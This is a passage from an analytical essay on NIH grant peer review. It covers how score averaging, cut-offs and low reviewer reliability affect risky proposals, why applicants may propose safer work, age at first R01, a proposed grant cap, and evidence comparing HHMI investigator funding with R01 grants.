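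Some other studies cited in this debate concern the applicant's record instead of the proposal. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does it Pay to do Novel Science?*, found that scientists with more novel past work were more likely to apply to a Swiss funding programme but less likely to win. That could reflect a penalty on novel people, on novel proposals, or on some other trait that such scientists share. A scientist with an adventurous record may send a funder her safest idea and pay for the bold one from another source, so her past papers may be a poor guide to what the panel read. Treating novelty as a stand-in for risk, as Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) do for the European Research Council in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, also calls for caution, because in the NIH data the correlation between novelty and the four measures of risk ranged from slightly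 negative to only 0.32. Packalen and Bhattacharya's work on the age of ideas concerns the papers that NIH grants produced, not reviewers' scores.

None of these studies randomly varied the novelty or risk of real proposals and then recorded the scores of a working NIH panel. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau's review of randomised experiments, revised in January 2026, notes that causal research on peer review remains limited. For now, I am most confident that reviewers give a lot of weight to what might go wrong, since experiments and renewal data both support this. The claim that they dislike novelty itself rests mainly on about 50 proposals at one medical school, and it probably holds only for very unfamiliar ideas that have no results yet.

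## How do averaging and cut-offs affect proposals that divide reviewers?

NIH averages a panel's scores, so a proposal that divides reviewers can lose to one that they all mildly like. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on NIH's scale, where 1 is best. The first gets 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.33, and the second gets 1, 1 and 6, an average of 2.67. An institute with a cut-off of 2.5 would fund the first proposal, which nobody thought exceptional, and reject the second, although two of the three reviewers gave it the best possible score.

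A critic has more influence than a supporter because good averages are already close to the best possible score. If all three reviewers give a proposal a 2, one of them could improve the average to 1.67 by switching to a 1, or worsen it to 4.33 by switching to a 9. A bigger panel reduces both effects but doesn't make them equal. If nineteen members of a panel of twenty vote 2, the last member can improve the average by 0.05 or worsen it by 0.35. Two 9s would bring the average to 2.7, enough to prevent funding for a proposal that the other eighteen members rated highly.

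### When does disagreement hurt a proposal?

Averaging doesn't always work against divisive proposals. A proposal's average depends partly on which reviewers it happens to get, and when reviewers disagree more, that average is harder to predict. Suppose the possible panel averages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the cut-off is again 2.5. The chance of funding then depends on the average we would expect and on the standard deviation, which measures how far panel averages typically stray from it:

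| Expected average | Chance of funding if the standard deviation is 0.5 | Chance if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6.7% |

More disagreement among reviewers lowers the chance of funding for a proposal that would normally clear the cut-off and raises it for one that would normally miss. When funders reject most applications, most proposals would normally miss, so on this arithmetic alone most applicants would benefit from disagreement. Three features of real panels make disagreement more harmful than it appears in the table.

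The scale stops at 1, the best score. Under the bell curve, the proposal with an expected average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 16% chance of an average better than 1, which no panel can award. A reviewer who thinks a proposal is the best of the year and one who thinks it is the best of the decade both have to vote 1, while a critic can still give a much worse score. Disagreement about a very good proposal therefore tends to make its average worse as well as less predictable.

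Criticism also seems to carry more weight than praise in discussion, as the experiment by Lane and colleagues suggested. Wang cites Carpenter and colleagues (2015), who studied many panels and found that discussion moved about one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often down than up.

Early triage gives a single critic even more power. About three reviewers score an NIH application before the panel decides whether to discuss it, so each has a third of the weight at that stage, but only a twentieth in the final vote of a twenty-member panel. One hostile reviewer may keep a strong proposal from reaching members who would have liked it. A weak proposal that draws three friendly reviewers will reach the full panel, whose other members will probably worsen its average score. Bad luck in the choice of reviewers is therefore less likely to be corrected than good luck. This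 difference is smaller if the other members follow the three who read the application closely.

These effects matter for bold research only if bold proposals divide reviewers. Risky proposals may do so. Wang notes that in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment with invented reviews, descriptions of riskier projects produced more widely spread scores. Novelty apparently doesn't increase disagreement, since reviewers at the 49 journals that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied disagreed about equally at every level of novelty, as did the evaluators at the medical school. Averaging is therefore more likely to contribute to a risk penalty than to a novelty penalty.

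### How would scientists use the scores?

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants to choose among proposals. In the main experiment, 313 scientists each ranked four sets of four projects in the order they would fund them. Every project had the title of a real NIH grant and thirty invented reviewer scores, shown with their average and standard deviation. The researchers randomised which scores each scientist saw to separate the influence of the average from that of the spread.

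The average review score mattered most. Improving it by one standard deviation raised the chance that a scientist would choose a project by 18 percentage points. Scientists also preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about. Among projects with the same average, increasing the variance of the scores by one standard deviation raised the chance by 1.8 points.

That small preference can reorder projects with similar average scores. In an example from the paper, converted here to NIH's scale, two projects both averaged 3.7, so NIH's rule would put both in the middle of the ranking. The scientists' preferences would put the more divisive one, with a variance of 9.5, at the 63rd percentile from the bottom and the other, with a variance of 3.3, at the 44th. The divisive project would also rank above one that had a better average, 3.5, and that reviewers mostly agreed on.

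The scientists in the experiment did not give bad scores extra weight. Changing a middling 5 to a 9 hurt a project about as much as changing it to a 1 helped. Carson and colleagues quote a seemingly conflicting result from Jerrim and de Vries (2020), that one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25% even when other reviewers rated it highly. Some of that drop would happen under any sensible rule, because a bad review worsens the average. The scientists also saw only a critic's score, whereas a panel hears the critic's reasons and may find them persuasive.

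Specialists were the most tolerant of disagreement. Scientists whose grants overlapped more with a project's subject gave more weight to the variance, and those furthest from the subject gave it almost none. This difference was clear among participants who said they always opened the abstracts and nearly absent among those who said they rarely did, which suggests that it came from understanding the science. Boudreau and colleagues found that specialists score proposals in their own area more harshly, but the two findings are compatible because a specialist may score harshly and still regard a colleague's objection as a normal part of scientific argument.

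A second experiment tested whether tight budgets make people more cautious. Another 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten, then had to drop one when the researchers cut the budget. They tended to drop a project that had divided reviewers more than the ones they kept. When the budget grew instead, they showed no particular preference for adding a divisive project. Budget cuts may therefore make panels more conservative, and later increases may not reverse the effect, although the evidence comes from a single hypothetical cut.

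To estimate how much NIH's portfolio would change if it adopted these preferences, Carson and colleagues applied them to four sets of scores, including two from real research competitions. They found that 4–6% of funding decisions would change, or about 10% using the preferences of the relative specialists. They suggest that a funder could get close to the scientists' preferences with one easy change: breaking ties in favour of the proposal its reviewers disagreed about more.

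The experiment has important limitations. Only about 9% of the scientists contacted completed either study, and nobody's money was at stake. Showing the standard deviation on the screen may also have encouraged participants to use it. More importantly, the experiment measured what scientists prefer, not whether divisive projects turn out better.

### How much do reviewers agree?

Disagreement is worth rewarding only if it reflects something about the proposal rather than just who happened to review it. Researchers assess this using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. At a reliability of 1, every reviewer would give a proposal the same score, while at 0 the score would depend entirely on the reviewer.

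Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated NIH review with 43 reviewers and 25 applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, and found no agreement among reviewers of the same application. This was partly because reviewers used the scale differently. Pier explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers translated the number of weaknesses they found into very different scores.

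Discussion led reviewers on the same panel to settle on a shared score, but different panels settled on different scores. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports results from four mock panels, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the meetings. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. NIH's percentiles can correct for a panel that is harsh on all applications, but not for one that happens to dislike a particular application.

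Pier and colleagues found no agreement, but NIH had eventually funded all 25 of the applications they studied, 16 of them at the first attempt. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, shows why this limits the finding. Across 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each with three reviewers, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was about 0.4. Among only the highest-ranked applications, the estimate fell and was sometimes zero, although the reviewers and their scores were the same. Good applications differ less from one another, so the same reviewer noise hides the differences. Reviewers may well be able to tell good applications from bad ones but not from very good ones.

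A larger experiment found a little more agreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists score 48 R01 proposals, so that about 26 people read each one. They included the original, rejected versions of proposals that NIH later funded, which gave a wider range of quality. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' overall scores has a reliability of only 0.2, and that twelve reviewers would be needed to reach 0.5. These figures follow a standard formula. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers' scores is

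*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at about 0.077, three reviewers give 0.2 and twelve give 0.5. Each additional reviewer helps, but by less than the one before.

Reviewers agreed most on the quality of the investigator and especially little on significance and innovation. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anyone can count an investigator's papers and grants. If so, a funder could get more consistent scores by emphasising track record, but this would give less weight to significance and innovation, the criteria that a bold proposal from an unknown scientist depends on most.

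Scores look somewhat more reliable in real competitions than in these experiments. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that average scores had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65, with three to five reviewers per application. These applications had not already survived a funding decision, which probably explains much of the difference from the NIH studies. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take at least eight reviewers per application, and about fourteen at one funder. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so training or replacing them would achieve little.

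Some programmes report high agreement between reviewers, including the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. But reviewers can give similar scores without reliably distinguishing between proposals. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers' scores were closest together also had the lowest reliability for a single review, 0.18, because most of its applications received similar scores. If every reviewer gives every proposal a 2 or a 3, their scores will rarely be far apart but will be little help in choosing between proposals.

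### Do better scores predict better research?

Even reviewers who agreed perfectly could be wrong. Lauer and colleagues (2015), whose study Wang summarises, examined 6,873 grants that NIH's heart, lung and blood institute had funded over thirty years. They tested whether review percentiles separated grants that led to a paper in the top 10% by citations from grants that did not. The area under the curve was 0.52, which means that if you picked one grant of each kind at random, the more successful one would have the better percentile 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

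This study has the same weakness as Pier and colleagues' sample, since it includes only applications that reviewers rated well enough for the institute to fund. It shows that the ranking among funded applications meant little, but it does not test whether they were better than the rejected ones. Other studies of funded grants are less discouraging. Wang reports that at a biological sciences funder, which funded 227 of 2,063 applications, better scores correlated moderately with later citations, though with wide variation.

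In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett and colleagues (2018) also used those 227 grants and found no association between citations and either the standard deviation or the range of an application's scores. This is some evidence against rewarding disagreement for its own sake, but it is weak evidence about proposals with one enthusiastic supporter and several critics, because the funder would usually have rejected them, leaving no citations to count.

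### What does unreliability mean for a strict cut-off?

With a cut-off, a small difference in scores can decide which proposal is funded. If individual reviewers' scores for a proposal have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of three scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is twice the gap between the two proposals at the start of this section. Another three reviewers could easily have ranked those proposals in the opposite order.

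Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) estimated how often this kind of luck changes the result. They took an Australian competition that had funded 620 of 2,705 applications and repeatedly redrew the scores to imitate different sets of reviewers. According to Wang, 59% of the funded applications lost in some of the draws, and only 9% of all applications won in every draw. An application that lost once in a thousand draws counts toward the 59% as much as one that lost in half of them, so the figure isn't the share of winners who owed their grants to luck. But even the best-rated proposals are at risk when there are very few reviewers. Wang also cites Mayo and colleagues (2006), who estimated that a competition's first-placed proposal would have gone unfunded in 9% to 35% of cases because of which two reviewers it drew.

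The problem gets worse as funding gets scarcer. Let a proposal's merit be the average score it would get from an enormous panel, and suppose that merit and reviewers' errors both follow normal distributions. The table shows what share of the proposals that deserve funding on merit would actually receive it:

| Reliability of the average score | Funder supports half of proposals | Funder supports a tenth |
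|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pure lottery) | 50% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 47% |

With a reliability of 0.5, a funder that supports half of its applicants funds three-quarters of the proposals in the true top half. If it can support only a tenth, it misses more than half of the best proposals. Its panels still do much better than a lottery over all the applications, so low reliability is a better argument against treating the cut-off as exact than for abandoning review. For this reason, Heyard and colleagues (2022) propose drawing lots among proposals close to the line. NIH's plan to report broad categories instead of final scores would also stop programme staff from reading much into a difference between a 23 and a 27. Applications near a category boundary would still depend on luck.

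More reviewers would make the results less arbitrary, but not necessarily bolder. If two-thirds of a very large panel gave a proposal a 1 (the best score) and the other third gave it a 6, its average would be 2.67. It would reliably lose to a proposal that two-thirds of the panel scored 2 and the rest scored 3, for an average of 2.33.

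## Do scientists propose safer work, and does starting later make them more cautious?

Panels can choose only among the proposals they receive, and a scientist who expects reviewers to reject a bold idea may submit a safer one. If enough applicants did this, a study of panel decisions could find no penalty for risk, because the panels would have seen few risky proposals.

### Why might applicants hold back?

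An applicant's interests differ from the funder's. Suppose a scientist thinks a safe proposal has a 25% chance of winning a grant and a bold one has a 15% chance, but the bold project would be worth three times as much to science. The bold proposal has the higher expected value for science (0.45 against 0.25). But either grant would pay the laboratory's staff equally well, so the scientist has good reason to submit the safe one.

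In 2016 research project grants paid about 79% of NIH-supported postdoctoral researchers, according to the National Academies' *The Next Generation of Biomedical and Behavioral Sciences Researchers* (2018). Many scientists at US medical schools also draw part of their pay from grants. If NIH declines to renew a grant, a laboratory may lose trained people before its head can apply again.

Low success rates may make applicants even more cautious, as argued in an American Academy of Arts and Sciences report cited by Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011) in *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*. Low success rates could also encourage bolder proposals, because a scientist whose ordinary proposal will probably be rejected has less to lose by submitting an unusual one. The effect depends on whether applicants think boldness helps a proposal stand out or gives reviewers a reason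 to reject it.

Demands for preliminary data favour ideas that have already passed their first tests, which need funding of their own. Established scientists often propose work that is nearly finished, complete it early, and spend the remaining money on pilot experiments for their next application. Such a proposal looks safe because its riskiest steps are over. Bold research can still happen this way, as Capecchi's did, but mainly in laboratories that already have a grant.

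New scientists depend more on their universities. Nancy Andrews, a former dean of Duke University's medical school, told the National Academies that a new assistant professor in a basic science department typically received $1.2–1.8 million to set up a laboratory, sometimes including three years' salary. That can pay for pilot experiments, but a scientist who spends it on an idea that fails may have little to show a grant panel when the money runs out.

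### What did the Fast Grants survey find?

Fast Grants, a programme that began giving scientists quick grants for COVID-19 research in 2020, surveyed its recipients about their other funding. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend that funding without constraints, and that 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

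Only 81 recipients answered, so the 78% represents about 63 people. They were also an unusual group, because Fast Grants had already selected them and scientists frustrated with ordinary funders may have been more likely to apply to a new one. The programme's founders were critics of conventional funding, and the question was hypothetical.

A large change is also not necessarily bold. A scientist with unrestricted money might drop a disease that she studies only because an institute pays for it, or spend ten years on a careful but predictable project. The 78% figure is decent evidence that funders' rules affect what these scientists work on, but by itself it is much weaker evidence about whether the rules make their work safer.

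### How old are scientists when they win a first R01?

If scientists without a secure grant have the most reason to be cautious, it matters how long they go without one. The table shows the average age at a first R01 or equivalent grant. The 1980 figure comes from Matthews and colleagues, the 1990 and 2016 figures from the National Academies, and the later ones from NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026).

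| Fiscal year | All | PhD | MD | MD-PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 35.7 | – | – | – |
| 1990 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2016 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| 2021 | 43.4 | 42.4 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 2025 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 44.9 | 46.0 |

Daniels (2015) reports that the average starting age of scientists with a medical degree rose from under 38 in 1980 to over 45 in 2013. The rise had stopped by 2021. Since then the median, which is less sensitive than the average to a few very late starters, has stayed at 42 or 43.

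The small fall since 2016 may not mean scientists are winning R01s earlier. NIH (2008) counted four types of grant as R01s or equivalents, and by 2026 it counted ten. One of the additions, the R35, goes to younger scientists, whose average age in 2025 was 40.1. Those whose first award was an ordinary R01 averaged 44.1, almost the same as the overall figure for 2016.

### Why did the age rise?

Longer training explains little of the rise in PhDs' average age at their first R01. The National Academies report that the median time to complete a life-sciences doctorate fell from 7.7 years in 1990 to 6.7 in 2015, while that average age rose by more than four years. Postdoctoral positions lasted about 4.5 years on average for several decades, although those data end in 2006. For people who earn both an MD and a PhD, training lengthened from 6.6 years in the 1980s to 8 in 2012, which could account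 for about a quarter of the rise in their age at a first R01.

The economist Benjamin Jones instead attributes the delay to how much more each generation has to learn before it can add anything new. In 2010 he reported that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. If growing knowledge is the main cause, funders can do little about the delay, because younger scientists would not be ready to use the money well.

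However, the age at a first R01 rose by about as much in 36 years as Jones's figure did in a century. Matthews and colleagues also found no significant increase in the age at which the biomedical Nobel laureates of 1980–2010 did their prize-winning work. Their sample of 96 laureates over 30 years may be too small to show a slow trend, but growing knowledge is unlikely to fully explain the rise in age at a first R01.

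An ageing workforce probably contributed indirectly to the rise in the average age of first-time winners, because older scientists hold posts and grants for which younger ones would otherwise compete. US universities can no longer make professors retire at a fixed age, and 75% of the faculty over 60 in a 2011 study expected to work past the usual retirement age. The share of NIH-supported investigators over 65 rose from 5% to 12% between 1998 and 2014, according to the National Academies.

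Tougher competition is the explanation for later starts that best fits the evidence. The share of biomedical PhDs who held a tenured or tenure-track post six to ten years after their degree fell from 29% in 1993 to 18% in 2013. New investigators' success rate for R01s and equivalents fell from 23% in 1998 to 15% in 2006. The average gap between a first and a second R01 hardly changed, which suggests that the delay comes from getting into the grant system. However, the National Academies say the precise reason is unclear.

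Part of the delay also arises because more scientists now apply first for an R21, a grant of up to two years and $275,000 for exploratory work. A scientist who wins a first R01 at 43 may therefore already have had an NIH grant. But winning an R21 does not improve a scientist's success rate for R01s.

### Are younger scientists bolder?

Matthews and colleagues estimated that the 96 laureates were 41 on average when they published their prize-winning work, and that 57% were younger than the average first-time NIH grantee of the same year. They suggest that late access to grants may hold back innovation.

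The comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out scientists who did not win a Nobel Prize. The average NIH investigator was 39 in 1980, and laboratories also had many younger students and postdocs. If most scientists were under 42, most discoveries would come from them even if age made no difference.

Young scientists can also do important work on someone else's grant. Of the 45 American laureates whose early funding Matthews and colleagues could verify, 16 had no NIH grant of their own for their prize-winning work. Seven of the 16 worked under another scientist's NIH grant, including Carol Greider, who began publishing her prize-winning research as a graduate student of about 24. She did this work without waiting for her own R01, but a late first R01 can leave young scientists dependent on a senior colleague's approval to pursue their ideas.

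In a 2019 study, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya used the text of nearly all biomedical papers published since 1946 to identify new ideas and the papers that built on them. Papers by scientists early in their careers, measured by how long they had been publishing, were more likely to build on new ideas. The papers most likely to do so paired an early-career first author, who usually does most of the work, with an experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory.

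The finding about pairs complicates the case for early independence, because it suggests that young scientists try new ideas most when they work with an experienced colleague. It may also reflect differences in funding, since a senior scientist with several grants can let a postdoc experiment. Readers cannot tell from a paper's text which of the two scientists chose the idea.

Using a new idea can also be a safe choice, as when a postdoc learns a fashionable method, so the result does not show that younger scientists take more risks.

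These studies compare scientists at different ages or career stages. To find out whether waiting longer for a first R01 makes scientists more cautious, researchers would need to compare similar scientists who won one at, say, 36 and 43. New investigators face a larger risk penalty at renewal, which gives them a reason to play safe and offers some indirect support for the idea that waiting makes them cautious. But that penalty would apply to them at any age.

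### Does NIH support recent ideas?

In 2020 Packalen and Bhattacharya used a similar measure to study which papers had NIH funding. Papers that built on fairly new ideas were more likely to have it than papers that built on old ones. But papers on very recent ideas were less likely to have it than papers on ideas at least seven years old. NIH's support for the most recent advances had also declined over time.

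The preference for newer ideas appeared mostly in basic science and not in clinical research. It came mainly from NIH giving more money to lively research areas. Within an area, NIH did not favour the more innovative papers.

Some of the delay would occur even if reviewers favored new ideas. A paper published in 2014 may come from an application written in 2010, which could not have mentioned an idea from 2012. The decline over time is harder to explain this way, unless the gap between applications and papers also grew. Packalen and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their results reflect both NIH's choices and the applications it received.

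Bhattacharya now directs NIH, and he argued from this research in the May 2026 issue of *Imprimis*, a Hillsdale College publication.

### Has giving early-career scientists an advantage worked?

NIH has favoured newcomers since 2007, when it set out to give new and experienced investigators similar success rates for new R01s. It especially favours early-stage investigators, who finished their training within the past ten years and have not yet won a substantial NIH grant. NIH tells reviewers to expect less preliminary data from them and to judge their approach more than their record. Institutes also relaxed their funding cut-offs. In 2017, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's cut-off for early-stage applicants was ten percentile points more generous than its regular one.

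The policy closed most of the gap in success rates. Matthews and colleagues report that 17% of first-time applicants and 18% of established ones succeeded in 2010. But the average age at a first R01 kept rising until at least 2016. Most applicants need an academic post before they can apply, so similar success rates do not help scientists who are still waiting for one.

The advantage also does little to protect early-stage applicants when NIH makes fewer awards. Figures from NIH (2026) imply that the share of them who won a new R01 or equivalent grant fell from 30% in 2023 to 19% in 2025. Established investigators' rate fell from 32% to 20%. The rates fell partly because NIH paid for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year, which used more of that year's budget.

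Scientists who were new to NIH but more than ten years past their training were the least likely to be funded, with a rate of 10% in 2025. They may have sent weaker proposals, but the ten-year limit also excludes them from the early-stage preference, so a policy meant to help people start sooner can put them further behind.

The number of early-stage grant winners recovered sharply in fiscal year 2026. NIH (2026) announced in October that it had funded a record 1,648, up from 1,144 the year before. These headcounts do not show whether the new grants support riskier research.

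### Would a cap on grants help?

NIH has also considered shifting grants away from scientists who hold several. *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021) found that funding became more concentrated from the start of the agency's 1998–2003 budget increase, and that the trend has since reversed only modestly. According to *NIH Seeks Community Input on Proposal to Cap Research Grants* (Cobb, 2026), NIH proposed a "Grant Support Index" about a decade ago to balance funding across its researchers. It later dropped the plan.

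In June 2026 NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) proposed a simpler limit of two, three or four research project grants per investigator, counting grants that they share with others:

| Cap | Investigators above it in 2025 | Money freed | Grants for other investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 1,900 |
| 3 | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 3,020 |
| 2 | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 5,230 |

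Under the main version of the plan, an investigator above the limit would have to give up one grant to renew another. Their university could end the surplus grant or ask NIH to transfer it to a colleague. NIH argues that extra money brings diminishing returns once a scientist is well funded, and that large teams tend to produce less innovative work than small ones. It expects more investigators to produce more ideas.

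NIH received nearly 3,300 comments on the proposed cap. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) counts 40% as opposed, 27% as supportive and 32% as mixed, but the commenters were volunteers, not a representative sample. Cobb reports that the biology federation FASEB recommended a cap of three. Critics expected some senior scientists to put a colleague's name on a grant while keeping control of the work, or to ask for fewer but larger grants. In August NIH was still considering the comments and had not announced a decision.

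Some opponents also feared that the cap would discourage ambitious science. They may have a point, because a scientist with three grants can rely on two dependable projects to pay the staff while the third tests an unlikely idea. With a cap of two, losing either grant would mean losing half of the laboratory's NIH grants, so the scientist might want both projects to be safe. The money freed by the cap could still produce bolder research overall, but only if its new recipients felt secure enough to propose it.

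## Does funding people instead of projects produce more breakthroughs?

Scientists would have less reason to propose safe work if one failed project could not end their funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) offers biomedical researchers something close to that security. Its investigators have published far more highly cited papers than accomplished scientists with NIH grants, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from HHMI's funding terms and how much from its choice of scientists.

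### How do HHMI's terms differ from an R01's?

The best-known comparison covers scientists whom HHMI appointed in the 1990s. The funding terms in the table come mostly from *NIH Peer Review*, a later essay by the same researchers (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012), with some details from MIT News.

| | HHMI investigator | R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of award | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
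| What reviewers judge | The scientist | A project with defined aims |
| Changing direction | Encouraged when an approach fails | Constrained by the project's aims |
| Failure in the first award | Lenient first review | Likely to cost the renewal |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Two more years of support | Funding stops |

HHMI eventually holds its investigators to account. Researchers found that performance affected the second review much more than the first. Investigators believed that reviewers at the first review mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain results.

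In practice the two kinds of funding overlap. José Luis Ricón points out on his blog Nintil that fewer than 10% of R01s last three years or less, so the difference in grant length is smaller than Azoulay and colleagues suggest when they call three years typical. Scientists with R01s also spend some of the money on work outside the proposal. HHMI investigators still apply to NIH. Feng Zhang, for example, has been an investigator since 2018 and won R01s in 2019 and 2020. Comparisons of HHMI investigators with NIH grantees are therefore often between people who have both kinds of money and people who have only NIH money.

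HHMI has become more generous since the 1990s. According to Ricón, its awards now nominally last seven years, HHMI renews more than 80% of them, and the median investigator keeps the funding for 16 years.

### Why would tolerating failure encourage bolder work?

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) examines how to pay someone who can either use a familiar method or try a new one. It shows that the best way to encourage the new method is to tolerate or even reward early failure, and to reward later success. The person also needs job security and prompt feedback.

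A simplified example shows why. Suppose a scientist has two funding periods and a standard method with a 50% chance of producing a good result in each. She also has a new idea that has a 40% chance of working in both periods and a 60% chance of never working. If it fails in the first period, she can switch to the standard method in the second.

With the standard method she can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 good results. If she tries the new idea first, she can expect 0.4 in the first period and 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7 in the second, or 1.1 in total. The idea is worth trying even though it will probably fail, because she finds out early whether to stay with it.

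The researcher's choice depends on when the funder judges her. If the funder renews her grant only after a success in the first period, she has a 50% chance of renewal with the standard method and 40% with the new idea, so she uses the standard method. If the funder pays for both periods and judges only the second, her chance of success is 50% with the standard method and 70% with the new idea, so she tries the new idea.

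The funder may not be able to see which method she chose, but her results offer some clues:

| First period, then second | Chance with the standard method | Chance if she tries the new idea first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 40% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 30% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 30% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 0% |

In this example, an early success followed by a failure happens only if she played safe, so a funder that wants exploration should not reward it. Manso reached a similar, more general result. He explains in *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) that under the best contract for exploration, success followed by failure pays less than failure followed by success, and may pay less than even two failures. But a scientist who did no work would also fail twice, so the funder still has to pay more for a late success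 than for a second failure.

Manso also gives academic tenure as an example of protection against failure. Tenure protects biomedical scientists less than one might expect because, as Ricón notes, in the US it normally covers nine months of salary a year and doesn't pay for staff or materials. A tenured biologist who loses her grants may keep her job but be unable to run experiments.

Funders can also be too tolerant, since ignoring early failure altogether encourages some ideas that are not worth the money. If the new idea had only a 25% chance of being right, trying it would produce 0.875 good results on average, fewer than the standard method. The scientist would still try it if the funder looked only at the second period, because her chance of success in that period would be 62.5% instead of 50%.

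Another model, by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), seems to favour the opposite policy. As Ricón describes it, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. He objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects, whereas scientists decide what to propose partly by how long they expect a funder to wait for results. Each policy could suit different work. Stopping early loses little when a quick experiment can show that an idea is bad, but it would end a slow project like Karikó's.

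Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. One group earned a fixed wage, a second earned a share of all its profits, and a third earned a share of its profits from the second half only. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of the people paid for late profits ended with the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for profits throughout. Security helped people find the best location, and adding a later reward helped more.

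The experiment supports the reasoning, though failure had few consequences for the participants. When a biologist spends three years on a wrong idea, a postdoc in the laboratory may be left without the publication they need to get a job. HHMI's terms protect the head of the laboratory much better than they protect the postdoc.

### What did the comparison with NIH grantees find?

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for the same effect among working scientists. They took 73 life scientists whom HHMI had appointed in 1993, 1994 or 1995 and tracked their work through 2006.

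HHMI appoints scientists who are already very successful, so comparing them with the average R01 holder would reveal little. A 2009 working version of the study instead compared them with two groups of more accomplished NIH-funded scientists: 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 winners of NIH's MERIT award, which extends an established investigator's R01 for up to five years after an excellent renewal score. The abstract of the published paper mentions only one control group, and the paper's main estimates use the prizewinners.

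The researchers then weighted the prizewinners to make them resemble the HHMI investigators more closely as a group. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from details such as career age, past NIH funding and number of high-impact last-author papers, and gave more weight to prizewinners with a higher chance. In a common version of this method, called propensity-score weighting, a prizewinner with an estimated 50% chance would count as one person and a prizewinner with a 10% chance would count as a ninth of a person.

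Finally, the researchers compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if HHMI investigators went from two hit papers a year to four while the weighted controls went from two to three, the estimated effect of HHMI funding would be one extra hit paper a year. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without HHMI funding.

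These are the main estimates for HHMI investigators relative to the prizewinners:

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 96% more |
| Flops | 35% more |

A flop here is a paper cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. Azoulay and colleagues see the extra flops as a sign that HHMI investigators took more risks, and as evidence against the idea that HHMI merely picked rising stars.

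The increase in flops is weaker evidence of riskier work than it seems, because the investigators also published more papers of every kind. With 39% more papers and 35% more flops, the share of papers that flopped would fall very slightly, while the share that became top-1% hits would rise by about 41%. Still, the result fits with riskier work, because the share of flops should have fallen further if the investigators had simply become better at everything.

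The researchers also found signs that the investigators had changed subjects. The keywords of their papers were more novel than the controls' and more likely to change after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The evidence on keyword novelty is the least convincing, because, as Ricón notes, the simplest estimate was not statistically significant and the others were small. He reads one as a difference of 0.027 years in the keywords' age, although it looks more like a proportional difference of about 3%. Either way, HHMI did not cause these scientists to abandon established topics in large numbers.

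The timing fits Manso's theory better. The two groups produced top-5% papers at similar rates before the appointments and for about three years afterwards. The controls may have been slightly ahead in that period, but the difference was not statistically significant. HHMI investigators began producing top-5% papers at a higher rate only after four or five years, about when a scientist who had tried something difficult might have results to publish.

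### Why did the press report a larger effect?

In 2009 MIT News reported that the HHMI investigators had produced twice as many top-5% papers as the prizewinners and three times as many top-1% papers. Three times as many would be 200% more, about double the published estimate of 96% more.

The press figures appear to compare the two groups' averages without the adjustments. Ricón gives the unadjusted ratios from the paper:

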